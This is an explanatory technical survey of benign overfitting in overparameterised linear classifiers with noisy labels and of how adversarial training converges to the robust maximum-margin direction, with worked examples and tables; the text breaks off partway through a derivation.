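# When adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and stay robust: benign overfitting of the robust maximum-margin solution

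## What is benign overfitting, and what changes when an adversary can move the test points?

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the classifier has a list w of d weights. It predicts the sign, +1 or −1, of the score wᵀx = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, summed over all d coordinates. The inputs with score zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary, which is perpendicular to w. Only the direction of w affects the predictions, because doubling every weight doubles every score without changing its sign.

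Training picks w from n labelled examples, and some of the labels are usually wrong because annotators make mistakes or records get mixed up. When the number of dimensions d exceeds n, a linear classifier can hardly avoid fitting these errors, although the standard advice in statistics is to leave them unfitted because a model flexible enough to reproduce them will predict badly on new data. Requiring a score of exactly +1 or −1 on each example gives n equations in d unknowns, which have a solution for practically any inputs and any labels. Such a model is overparameterised. It has infinitely many perfect fits, as *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) pointed out for the prediction of numerical values, so its accuracy on new data depends on which one training finds.

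Benign overfitting occurs when a classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and its error on new data is still close to the lowest that any classifier could achieve. "Overfitting" is used literally here, as in *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, and does not imply bad predictions. Neural networks drew attention to the phenomenon, but it also occurs in other models. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces it with a Gaussian process, a classical statistical method, which fits noisy image labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well.

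Chatterji and Long (2021) proved the basic theorem for linear classifiers in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*. They also ran a simulation with 100 training examples, 5% wrong labels and between 100 and 3,000 dimensions. Training error was zero in every run. Test error fell as the dimension grew past 100, then rose again as more uninformative coordinates were added. They attribute the fall to the spare coordinates, which the classifier can use to fit the wrong labels. In high dimension the random parts of two examples are nearly perpendicular, so w can include a small component along the random part of one mislabelled example. This component is enough to move that example's score to the side that matches its wrong label, but it barely changes the score of a fresh test point.

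### Adding an adversary

The last step of that explanation relies on the test point being random. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change to an input chosen to make the classifier err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour in high dimension is enough to make a classifier vulnerable to such perturbations, because many tiny changes, each in the direction that favours the wrong label, add up to a large change in the score.

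Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, isolate the same effect in a linear regression with one informative direction and many nuisance directions. Any predictor built from the training examples keeps some component along the nuisance directions. This component affects the error on random test points only through its average squared size, but an attacker can align the perturbation with it, so low adversarial sensitivity requires more training data than low test error. In the noisy linear regressions of *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the interpolating solution's ordinary risk goes to zero as the sample grows, while its adversarial risk goes to infinity.

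Those results concern squared error on a numerical target. A classifier only has to get the sign right, and it can also train against the attack. Adversarial training does this by solving a min-max problem:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max { loss(yᵢwᵀ(xᵢ + δᵢ)) : ‖δᵢ‖p ≤ ε }

The inner maximum finds the most damaging perturbation δᵢ of each training example within a budget ε, measured in the ℓp norm. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to do as well as possible on the perturbed examples. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, still ranks adversarial training among the most reliable defences, though it requires a lot of computation. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), Chen, Cao and Gu (2023) opened the question of whether overfitting can stay benign under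 adversarial training, and proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that it can when perturbations are moderate.

### The noisy mixture model

Nearly all of the theory uses one model of the data:

1. The true label ỹ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. The input is x = ỹμ + ξ. The fixed vector μ is the centre of the positive cluster and −μ the centre of the negative one. The noise ξ has d independent coordinates with mean zero.
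3. The observed label y equals −ỹ with probability η, which is below 1/2, and equals ỹ otherwise.

The classifier sees x and y in training but never ỹ. As here, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) flip labels independently of the input in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*. Chatterji and Long, and later Chen and colleagues, allow the wrong labels to fall on whichever inputs do the most harm, as long as their overall share stays within η. These last two papers assume sub-Gaussian noise, meaning that large values are about as rare as under a normal distribution or rarer.

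If each noise coordinate has variance 1, then ξ has length about √d, or 100 in 10,000 dimensions. A vector μ of length 8 is much shorter, but it still separates the clusters almost perfectly because the noise has a standard deviation of only 1 along any single direction. The direction of μ is hard to find from few examples.

The clusters mirror each other, so the boundary can pass through the origin and the classifier needs no constant term. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) finds that adding one does not change the asymptotic threshold for benign overfitting when the noise is equally strong in all directions.

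The clean error of w is the probability that the sign of wᵀx differs from y on a fresh draw. The robust error is the probability that some δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε makes the sign of wᵀ(x + δ) differ from y. Robust error is never smaller than clean error, because δ = 0 is allowed. Neither can be below η, because both are measured against the observed label y, and even a classifier that always returned ỹ would disagree with y on a fraction η of draws.

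### What the worst attack costs

For a linear score the inner maximum has a closed form. Hölder's inequality states that |wᵀδ| ≤ ‖w‖q‖δ‖p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, and for every w some δ attains equality. The norm ‖w‖q is the dual of the attack norm. An attacker with budget ε can therefore lower the score in favour of the label by exactly ε‖w‖q:

min { y wᵀ(x + δ) : ‖δ‖p ≤ ε } = y wᵀx − ε‖w‖q

Take w = (3, 4), the point x = (2, 0) with label +1, and ε = 1. The score before any attack is 6.

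| Attack norm | Dual norm of w | Worst δ | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 (largest weight) | (0, −1) | 2 |
| ℓ2 | 5 (Euclidean length) | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 (sum of absolute weights) | (−1, −1) | −1 |

The ℓ1 attacker puts the entire perturbation on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and the ℓ2 attacker moves the point straight towards the boundary. Only the ℓ∞ attacker, who can shift both coordinates by the full amount, changes the prediction. In two dimensions, the three attacks reduce the margin by similar amounts. In d dimensions, the sum of the absolute weights can be √d times the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

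The formula also simplifies training by removing the search over perturbations. With the exponential loss that Chen and colleagues use, the loss on one attacked example is exp(−yᵢwᵀxᵢ + ε‖w‖q). Gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the robust maximum-margin classifier, the direction that maximizes the smallest training score after attack.

### The robust error of a given direction

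Let the noise now be standard Gaussian and the attack ℓ2, and let w be any fixed nonzero weight vector. The robust error then follows by direct calculation. Write a = μᵀw/‖w‖ for the centre distance, the distance from a cluster centre to the decision boundary, where ‖·‖ without a subscript is the Euclidean length. Dividing the score by ‖w‖ gives

ỹwᵀx/‖w‖ = a + z,

where z is a standard normal variable, because the projection of ξ on a unit vector is standard normal. The attack lowers the score in favour of the observed label by ε on this scale.

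With probability 1 − η the observed label is correct. The attack then succeeds when a + z < ε, which has probability Φ(ε − a), Φ being the standard normal distribution function. With probability η the label is flipped, the score in favour of it is −(a + z), and the attacked classifier disagrees with the label when −(a + z) < ε. That has probability Φ(ε + a). Altogether:

**robust error = (1 − η)Φ(ε − a) + ηΦ(ε + a)**

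At η = 0 this reduces to Φ(ε − a), which matches the formula Kumano proves for Gaussian clusters without label noise when the covariance is the identity. At ε = 0 it gives the clean error, η + (1 − 2η)Φ(−a).

With 10% wrong labels and a centre distance of 4, the numbers come out as follows.

| ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.120 | 0.243 | 0.550 | 0.857 | 0.980 |

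When a exceeds ε by several units, the robust error is about η. When ε exceeds a by several units, it approaches 1, which is much worse than the error from ignoring the input. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) point out in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* that a classifier that always answers +1 has robust error 1/2, since no perturbation can change its answer. The linear classifier in the last column has a clean error of 0.100, close to the minimum, yet the attacker can push almost every test point across its boundary. A random perturbation would not do this, because in 10,000 dimensions a random shift of length 6 typically moves the normalised score by about 6/√d = 0.06, while the attacker's shift moves it by the full 6.

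By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a is at most ‖μ‖, and w = μ attains that value. Increasing a from zero always lowers the error, because the term for correct labels falls faster than the term for flipped labels rises. This holds because η is below 1/2 and the normal density is at least as high at ε − a as at ε + a. So a = ‖μ‖ is the benchmark for ℓ2 attacks, and w = μ is the best linear direction for both clean and robust error.

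*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) shows that with correct labels, balanced classes and ε < ‖μ‖, no classifier, linear or curved, has lower robust error than the direction μ. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, no classifier beats guessing. Another direct calculation shows that label noise hardly changes this. For any classifier, let R be its robust error against the true label and V the share of test points on which the attacker can change the prediction. An attackable point counts as an error whatever its label, and on the remaining points a label flip makes right predictions wrong and wrong ones right. The robust error against observed labels is therefore η + (1 − 2η)R + ηV. Since R is at least Φ(ε − ‖μ‖), with equality for the direction μ, and V is at most R, the direction μ has robust error against observed labels within ηΦ(ε − ‖μ‖) of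 the lowest possible.

The agreement between the clean and robust optima is specific to this symmetrical case. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, Kumano's characterisation of the optimal robust classifier generally gives a different direction from the clean one. Under other attack norms, the Euclidean length of μ also does not determine the best robust error. Dan and colleagues compare two choices of μ, both of Euclidean length 6, under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 6/√d. The best robust error is close to zero in high dimension if μ has all its length in one coordinate, but if μ is spread evenly over all coordinates, the attacker can cancel it completely and no classifier achieves a robust error below 1/2.

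For sub-Gaussian noise, there is no exact formula for the error, only upper bounds of the same form. Chatterji and Long bound the clean error by η + exp(−ca²) for positive a, where c is a constant. In the corresponding step, Chen and colleagues bound the robust error by η + exp(−c(a − ε‖w‖q/‖w‖)²) when a > ε‖w‖q/‖w‖. These bounds can guarantee that a classifier is robust, but the Gaussian formula is better for showing that one fails, which upper bounds cannot do.

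### Two terms made precise

Here, an error is "near-optimal" if it exceeds η by an amount that tends to zero as the dimension grows, with high probability over the training set, under each result's conditions on n, μ and ε. This follows Hashimoto and colleagues' definition, which requires convergence to the lowest achievable error. In the Gaussian ℓ2 case, with η fixed, clean error is near-optimal exactly when a tends to infinity, and robust error is near-optimal exactly when a − ε does. A classifier can therefore have near-optimal clean error even if its robust error is far above η.

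A classifier "fits the noisy labels robustly" if yᵢwᵀxᵢ > ε‖w‖q for every training example, so that no allowed perturbation changes its prediction. For ℓ2 attacks, this means every training point lies more than ε from the boundary, on the side of its observed label. Robust benign overfitting requires both this robust fit and near-optimal robust error. A mislabelled training point must then lie more than ε from the boundary on the wrong side, while almost all fresh points from the same cluster lie more than ε from it on the right side.

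## Which classifier does adversarial training converge to?

If some weight vector fits every training label robustly, the adversarial training loss has no minimiser. Suppose a unit vector u gives every training example a score of at least 0.1 after the worst attack. Then 100u has attacked scores of at least 10 and an exponential loss of at most e⁻¹⁰, and 1,000u has a loss of at most e⁻¹⁰⁰. Scaling u up further drives the loss towards zero, but no finite weight vector w reaches zero because every exponential is positive. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening w. Predictions depend only on the direction w/‖w‖, so the limit of that direction determines which classifier training converges to.

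Many directions bring the loss to zero as the weight vector grows, and how quickly each does so depends on its smallest attacked score. If that score is s, the loss, an average of n exponentials, lies between e⁻ˢ/n and e⁻ˢ. Stretching a unit vector u to length L multiplies its smallest attacked score by L. Among very long vectors of equal length, the direction whose smallest attacked score is largest therefore has the lowest loss, up to a factor of n.

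Without an adversary, that direction is the direction of the maximum-margin classifier ŵ, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on its observed label. The distance from its boundary to the nearest training example is the training margin m = 1/‖ŵ‖, the largest of any linear classifier through the origin. When d exceeds n, ŵ exists for practically any labels, including wrong ones. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that ordinary gradient descent converges in direction to ŵ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, late in training, the norm grows while the direction slowly rotates towards this solution.

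### ℓ2 attacks leave the limit unchanged

An ℓ2 attack lowers the score of every example by ε‖w‖, which is the same number ε for every unit vector w:

min over i of (yᵢwᵀxᵢ − ε‖w‖) = (min over i of yᵢwᵀxᵢ) − ε, for ‖w‖ = 1.

Subtracting a constant does not change which w maximises the right-hand side, so the robust maximum-margin direction is ŵ/‖ŵ‖ and its smallest attacked score is m − ε.

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that adversarial training by gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest robust margin. The theorem assumes the exponential loss, a start at w = 0, training inputs of length at most 1 (which rescaling the data can ensure) and ε < m. The first step has size 1, and later steps have a constant size below a bound that depends on m and ε. The theorem also assumes that the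 support vectors, the examples at distance exactly m from the boundary of ŵ, span the whole input space.

The last condition cannot hold when d exceeds n, because n vectors span at most n dimensions. However, it only needs to hold within the subspace that the training examples span. Gradient descent started at zero never leaves that subspace, because every update is a combination of training examples and the current w. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) also obtain the same limit without any condition on the support vectors, though for training with infinitesimally small steps. The limit therefore holds for overparameterised data, and the spanning condition mainly affects the speed of convergence.

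### Other attack norms change the direction

Under an ℓp attack with p ≠ 2, the cost ε‖w‖q differs from one unit vector to another, so a direction with a slightly smaller margin can be better after the attack. Li and colleagues show that gradient descent then converges to the solution of

minimise ½‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖q for every i,

provided that ε is below the ℓp margin, the largest ℓp distance that a linear boundary can keep from all training examples while fitting their labels. This solution points along the robust maximum-margin direction. Geometrically, it is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier for an enlarged data set, in which an ℓp ball of radius ε replaces each example.

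Li and colleagues also give a second form of the problem, which explains the name "mixed-norm margin":

minimise ‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖q subject to yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

The constant λ > 0 depends on ε and the data. For q = 2, the two terms are multiples of the same norm, so the solution is again ŵ.

A data set with two examples shows the change of direction. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) uses x₁ = (1/2, 1/4) and x₂ = (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1. By direct calculation, the highest score a unit vector can give x₁ without an attack is the length of x₁, √5/4 ≈ 0.559. The direction of x₁, (2, 1)/√5, attains this score and gives x₂ a higher one, so it is the maximum-margin direction and m ≈ 0.559.

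Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker lowers both coordinates by ε. For ε < 1/4, x₁ moves to (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε), and the best direction points along this shifted example. Once ε reaches 1/4, the attacker can cancel the second coordinate of x₁. Putting weight on that coordinate then cannot increase the robust margin, so the best direction is (1, 0).

| ε (ℓ∞) | Robust maximum-margin direction | Smallest attacked score | Smallest attacked score of (2, 1)/√5 |
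|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.894, 0.447) | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| 0.1 | (0.936, 0.351) | 0.427 | 0.425 |
| 0.2 | (0.986, 0.164) | 0.304 | 0.291 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.224 |
| 0.4 | (1, 0) | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| 0.45 | (1, 0) | 0.050 | −0.045 |

For small ε the two classifiers are almost equally good. At ε = 0.45 the ordinary one misclassifies the attacked x₁, but the robust one fits both labels for every ε below 1/2, the ℓ∞ margin of this data set. Under an ℓ2 attack, the robust classifier's direction would stay at (2, 1)/√5 for every ε up to 0.559.

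ℓ2 has a special role because gradient descent measures the length of its steps in the ℓ2 norm. Tsilivis and colleagues study steepest descent, which generalises gradient descent by measuring step length in another norm, ℓr. They prove that adversarial training then converges to the solution with the smallest ℓr norm among those with attacked scores of at least 1. The two-line argument above also applies whenever r equals q, the dual of the attack norm. For example, coordinate descent changes one weight at a time and corresponds to r = 1, so ℓ∞ attacks leave its limit unchanged, but ℓ2 attacks can move it.

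Adam, an adaptive optimiser, behaves differently from gradient descent even on clean data. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam maximises the smallest training score among weight vectors whose largest absolute weight is at most 1. So although ordinary and ℓ2 adversarial training converge to the same classifier under gradient descent, there is no reason to expect this under Adam. The choice of optimiser matters less as ε grows, and according to Tsilivis and colleagues, all the solutions coincide when ε reaches the ℓp margin.

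### How fast training gets there

Ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size approaches ŵ slowly, with an error of about 1/log T after T steps. The gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so the length of w grows only like log T. The component of w perpendicular to ŵ stays bounded, and the error in direction is roughly this component divided by the length of w.

Li and colleagues found that ℓ2 adversarial training can reduce the error to about 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The attack reduces the smallest score per unit length from m to m − ε, so w must be longer to reach the same loss. They show that its length after T steps is at least of order log T/(m − ε). At a fixed ε, this improves only the constant. With ε = 0.9m, for instance, the bound is ten times the bound without an attack, but it still grows logarithmically. To get the faster rate, they fix T in advance and choose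 ε so that m − ε is about 1/√T, which makes the length grow like √T.

Their simulation used four points in the plane with m = 1 and ε = 0.95. Over 25,000 steps, adversarial training approached the maximum-margin direction much faster than ordinary training, even with a step size one-tenth as large. Tuning ε is difficult in practice because it requires knowing m before training, and a value slightly too large makes a robust fit impossible.

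Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, instead study how many steps guarantee that every training example lies at least ε from the boundary. For ℓ2 adversarial training by gradient descent, the number of steps sufficient for this is polynomial in 1/(m − ε), whereas ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many.

They also show that adversarial examples alone do not guarantee a large margin. Their example starts with two data points, γv with label +1 and −γv with label −1, where v is a unit vector. Each round perturbs these points to attack the current classifier, adds the perturbed points to the data, and replaces the classifier with any linear one that fits everything collected so far. In the worst case, the margin can stay at or below a chosen δ ≤ ε for ½exp(c(d − 1)δ²/(γ + δ)²) rounds, where c is a constant.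 High-dimensional space has so many nearly perpendicular directions that unlucky choices of separator can keep missing those with a large margin. Updating the classifier with gradient steps instead avoids this worst case.

Later work removed the apparent speed advantage of adversarial training. In *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) divide each step by the current loss to compensate for the shrinking gradient. They also analyse a version with Nesterov acceleration, which carries momentum over from earlier steps. The table gives the gap to the best possible margin after T steps, leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on n.

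| Step rule | Ordinary training | ℓ2 adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Constant step | 1/log T | 1/log T at fixed ε; 1/√T with ε tuned to T |
| Step divided by the loss | 1/T | 1/T |
| Step divided by the loss, with acceleration | 1/T² | 1/T² |

For ℓ2 attacks, these faster results assume ε < m/2 without acceleration and ε < m/3 with it, so they do not depend on ε approaching the margin. The earlier difference in speed came from the constant step size.

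Constant-step training converges slowly under ℓ∞ attacks, which the analysis of Wang and colleagues does not cover. Feng and Paudice prove convergence at any constant step size for the logistic loss, which has the same exponential tail, whereas the ℓ∞ theorem of Li and colleagues required step sizes exponentially small in √d. After t steps, the distance to the limiting direction falls like ln ln t/ln t, and the two-example data set above with ε = 1/4 shows that this rate cannot be improved in general. The ratio ln ln t/ln t is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

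High dimension can slow convergence further. For every number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a single training example on which the attacked loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. The example has one large coordinate and 16T⁴ tiny ones. During training, the weights on the tiny coordinates jump back and forth across zero, and the ℓ∞ attacker can exploit all of them at once. Convergence can also be slow in non-linear models, since *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proves a rate of 1/ln t for the margin in a simple non-linear network. A theorem about the limiting classifier may therefore describe a real training run poorly.

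### When ε exceeds the margin

The behaviour changes once ε is larger than the ℓp margin, which for ℓ2 attacks is m. By the definition of the margin, every w then has at least one training example whose attacked score is negative. No linear classifier through the origin fits all the labels robustly. Li and colleagues point out that lengthening w now makes the loss on such an example grow exponentially, so the loss has a finite minimiser, which they show to be unique. It also minimises

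(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−yᵢwᵀxᵢ) + λ‖w‖q

for some λ > 0. Adversarial training has become ordinary fitting with a penalty on the size of the weights. Setting the gradient to zero shows that, when the minimiser is not zero, λ equals ε times the clean training loss there.

For ℓ2 attacks, the same condition reveals how the direction changes. A nonzero minimiser w has to satisfy

Σᵢ pᵢyᵢxᵢ = ε w/‖w‖, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−yᵢwᵀxᵢ) and Σᵢ pᵢ = 1.

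So w points along a weighted average of the signed examples yᵢxᵢ, and this average has length ε. Examples with lower scores receive more weight. The shortest such average has length m and points along ŵ, so no finite minimiser exists for ε < m. As ε rises above m, the weights become more equal and w turns from ŵ towards the plain average x̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. When ε reaches ‖x̄‖, the minimiser is w = 0, and training no longer yields a classifier.

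In the two-example data set, m is 0.559 and the plain average (1/2, 3/8) has length 0.625. At ε = 0.6, the minimiser is about (4.36, 2.89) and lies between the two directions. It still classifies both original examples correctly, but it misclassifies x₁ under attack, with attacked scores of −0.24 for x₁ and 0.49 for x₂.

### The consequence for robustness

For ℓ2 attacks with ε below m, adversarial training and ordinary training both converge to the direction of ŵ, so in the limit they have the same clean error and the same robust error against a test-time attack of any size. Ordinary gradient descent never trains on perturbed examples, but the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example tends to m, so it eventually fits the labels robustly at every ε < m.

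Any advantage of adversarial training would therefore have to arise before convergence, or from an optimiser with a different limit. Raising ε above m changes the limiting direction under gradient descent, possibly for the better, but the classifier then no longer robustly fits all the training labels. So whether robust benign overfitting occurs under ℓ2 attacks depends on how ε compares with the ordinary maximum-margin classifier's training margin m and centre distance a.

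## How well does a classifier that fits wrong labels find the true direction?

Without an adversary, the relevant classifier is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier ŵ. With standard Gaussian noise, its clean error is η + (1 − 2η)Φ(−a), which depends on ŵ only through the centre distance a. This distance would be ‖μ‖ if ŵ pointed along μ, but ŵ must give every mislabelled training example a score of at least 1 on the wrong side, which tilts it away from μ. If ‖μ‖ is large, a can be much smaller than ‖μ‖ and the clean error will still be close to η, because a centre distance of 3 already brings it within 0.0014 of η.

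### Nearly orthogonal noise

With 100 training examples in d = 10,000 dimensions, the noise vectors ξᵢ are nearly orthogonal. Each has a squared length close to d. The inner product of two different noise vectors is a sum of d independent terms with mean 0 and variance 1, so its typical size is √d = 100. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about 1/√d = 0.01, and the largest cosine among the 4,950 pairs is only about 0.04.

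Suppose a mislabelled example's score under w is too low by 1 to fit its wrong label. Adding yᵢξᵢ/d to w raises this score by ‖ξᵢ‖²/d, which is about 1, but moves the score of any other training example or fresh test point by only about 1/√d = 0.01. Correcting all 100 examples this way moves a fresh point's score by about √(n/d) = 0.1, because the shifts have random signs and partly cancel.

A new point from the positive cluster thus has the score μᵀw plus a random disturbance of about 0.1. The classifier is accurate if μᵀw is several times larger than this disturbance, even if μᵀw is well below 1. Chatterji and Long point out that the angle between w and μ does not need to be small. Similarly, if 100 independent experts are each right with probability 3/4, their majority vote is still over 95% accurate after someone reverses 25 of the votes.

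### The first theorem

Chatterji and Long prove their bound for a failure probability δ and a sufficiently large constant C, under the following conditions:

- Up to a rotation, the noise has independent sub-Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and sub-Gaussian norm at most 1, which fixes the scale. Its expected squared length is at least κd for some constant κ > 0.
- The share η of wrong labels is at most 1/C.
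- δ is below 1/C, and n ≥ C log(1/δ).
- d ≥ Cn‖μ‖² and d ≥ Cn² log(n/δ).
- ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, some linear classifier then fits all the training labels, and the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

**clean error ≤ η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d)**

for a constant c that depends only on κ. The condition d ≥ Cn‖μ‖² restricts the theorem to weak signals, with ρ = n‖μ‖²/d at most 1/C. The condition d ≥ Cn² log(n/δ) ensures that even the summed overlaps of one noise vector with all the others stay small compared with its own squared length. It is demanding: for n = 100, n² log n is already about 46,000.

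If n stays fixed while d grows, the bound tends to η when ‖μ‖ grows like d^β with β above 1/4 and at most 1/2. If μ has s nonzero coordinates, all of the same fixed size, then ‖μ‖⁴ is proportional to s², so s must grow faster than √d. This requirement is close to the weakest possible, since Jin showed in 2009 that for fixed n, learning is in a sense impossible when s is at most of order √d, even with correct labels. In simulations by Chatterji and Long with 100 examples and 10% wrong labels, the test error stayed constant as d grew with s = √d, but approached the noise level with s = d^0.55 or s = d^0.65.

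The proof follows gradient descent on the exponential loss, where each step adds to w a sum of the signed examples yᵢxᵢ, weighted by their current losses. Mislabelled examples could dominate this sum if their losses stayed high late in training, but near-orthogonality prevents this. If the examples were exactly orthogonal and equally long, each would affect only its own score, and all the losses would fall at the same rate. Chatterji and Long prove that for nearly orthogonal examples, the ratio between any two losses stays below a constant throughout training. The mislabelled examples therefore always have a small share of the total weight, and every step increases μᵀw by at least a constant times ‖μ‖² times the total loss. Each step also increases the length of w by at most a constant times √d times the total loss. Dividing the first bound by the second gives a ≥ ‖μ‖²/(c′√d) for some constant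 c′, and squaring this gives the exponent ‖μ‖⁴/d.

The bound on the length of w is loose because it uses the triangle inequality, which allows for all n examples pointing the same way. With equal weights, n vectors of length √d in the same direction would sum to a vector of length n√d, but n nearly orthogonal ones sum to a vector of length only √(nd). By direct calculation, using this shorter length multiplies the bound on a by √n and the exponent by n. This step does not depend on which labels are wrong, so the harmful placement of errors that Chatterji and Long allow does not explain the missing factor.

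### When every example is a support vector

The maximum-margin classifier generally has no closed formula, because some examples have a score of exactly 1 and others a higher one, and it is hard to know in advance which are which. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, show that high dimension removes this difficulty. With enough dimensions, every training example has a score of exactly 1 on its observed label, so all n examples are support vectors. The classifier is then the shortest solution of n linear equations,

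ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where the rows of X are the training inputs and y lists the observed labels. This formula holds whenever each entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y has the same sign as the corresponding label.

For standard Gaussian noise and correct labels, Wang and Thrampoulidis prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − C/n if

d > 10n log n + n − 1 and d > C′n‖μ‖√log(2n).

For n = 100, the first condition requires about 4,700 dimensions. To test the form of the second, more general condition, they simulated five signal strengths with up to 150 examples in 1,500 dimensions. Stronger signals produced fewer support vectors, but the five curves nearly coincided once they rescaled the horizontal axis to match that condition.

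When each label is wrong with a small constant probability η, the proof also requires d > Cn‖μ‖², so it covers only weak signals. The clean error is then at most η + exp(−cn‖μ‖⁴/d), up to corrections that vanish as d/n and ‖μ‖ grow. This exponent contains the factor n that the first theorem lacks. The required dimension also falls from order n² log n to n log n. This reduction relies on special properties of Gaussian noise.

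Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, use the same formula for sub-Gaussian noise but assume that all the labels are correct. Overfitting is still a meaningful question there, because the clusters overlap and even the best classifier makes some errors. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, d ≥ C max(n², n‖μ‖√log n) and ‖μ‖ ≥ C, they obtain

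clean error ≤ exp(−cn‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d)).

The fraction in the exponent equals ‖μ‖²ρ/(1 + ρ), which is about n‖μ‖⁴/d when the signal is weak and about ‖μ‖² when it is strong. The best direction, w = μ, also gives an exponent of order ‖μ‖². For Gaussian noise, Cao and colleagues prove lower bounds that match in both ranges up to constants, so the exponent cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

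Finding the true direction can be much easier when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Cao and colleagues consider noise whose variance along the k-th direction is k^(−r), with n fixed. For r below 1/2, it is enough for ‖μ‖ to grow faster than d^(1/4 − r/2). For r between 1/2 and 1, any growth of ‖μ‖ is enough, however slow.

### Wrong labels cap the benefit of a strong signal

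With correct labels, moving the clusters further apart always helps. Hashimoto and colleagues discovered that with wrong labels it helps only up to a point. For sub-Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction and labels flipped at random, their bound is

**clean error ≤ η + (1 − η) exp(−c(1 − 2η)² / (n/d + d/(n‖μ‖⁴))).**

The result holds with probability at least 1 − 1/n if d ≥ Cn²/η² and both n and ‖μ‖ exceed constants that depend on η. It also requires either that d ≥ Cn‖μ‖√log n, or that ‖μ‖ ≥ C√log n and d ≥ Cn√log n. The second option sets no upper limit on ‖μ‖, so this is the first result for noisy labels that covers strong signals.

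The terms n/d and d/(n‖μ‖⁴) are equal when ‖μ‖² = d/n (ρ = 1). For weaker signals the second term is larger, and the exponent is of order n‖μ‖⁴/d, as in the theorem of Wang and Thrampoulidis. For stronger signals the first term is larger, and the exponent levels off at order d/n, so increasing ‖μ‖ further does not improve the bound.

An upper bound could level off merely because its proof is wasteful. Hashimoto and colleagues rule this out by showing that for Gaussian noise the excess error, meaning the clean error minus η, really behaves this way. It equals (1 − 2η)Φ(−a), where for fixed η the quantity 1/a² lies within constant factors of

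ηn/d + 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴).

So when d is much larger than n² and η is fixed, overfitting is benign if ‖μ‖ is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4), and not benign if ‖μ‖ is of that order or smaller.

Their geometric explanation starts by multiplying every training input by its observed label. The correctly labelled examples then lie near a sphere of radius √d around μ, and the mislabelled ones near a sphere of the same radius around −μ. The maximum-margin classifier has to keep both groups on the same side of its boundary. If the centres are close together, the two groups almost coincide and the wrong labels make little difference. As μ and −μ move apart, the boundary has to become closer to parallel with the line between them, so ŵ becomes closer to perpendicular to μ.

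In high dimension, nearly all of a large sphere's surface lies within a few units of any plane through its centre. A boundary at distance a from the centre cuts off at most a share 2exp(−ca²) of the surface, for any dimension d. On a sphere of radius 100, a distance of 5 leaves almost the whole surface on the correct side. In low dimension, a boundary this close to the centre would cut off almost half of the sphere, and the test error would be very high.

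The argument only needs the noise vectors to be nearly orthogonal, so they can have quite different lengths, and their coordinates do not have to be sub-Gaussian. Hashimoto and colleagues still prove benign overfitting for coordinates with slightly more than two finite moments, though the proof needs a higher dimension and the error bound falls polynomially instead of exponentially. In their simulations with heavy-tailed noise from Student's t-distribution, the error fell towards η when the noise had 2.1 or more finite moments, and seemed not to when it had 1.9 or fewer.

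### A direct calculation of the margin and the centre distance

For standard Gaussian noise, a short calculation gives m and a, including their constants. It assumes that d is well above n log n, η is fixed and positive, exactly ηn training labels are wrong, and ‖μ‖ is large.

Split the weight vector into a part along μ and a part v orthogonal to it:

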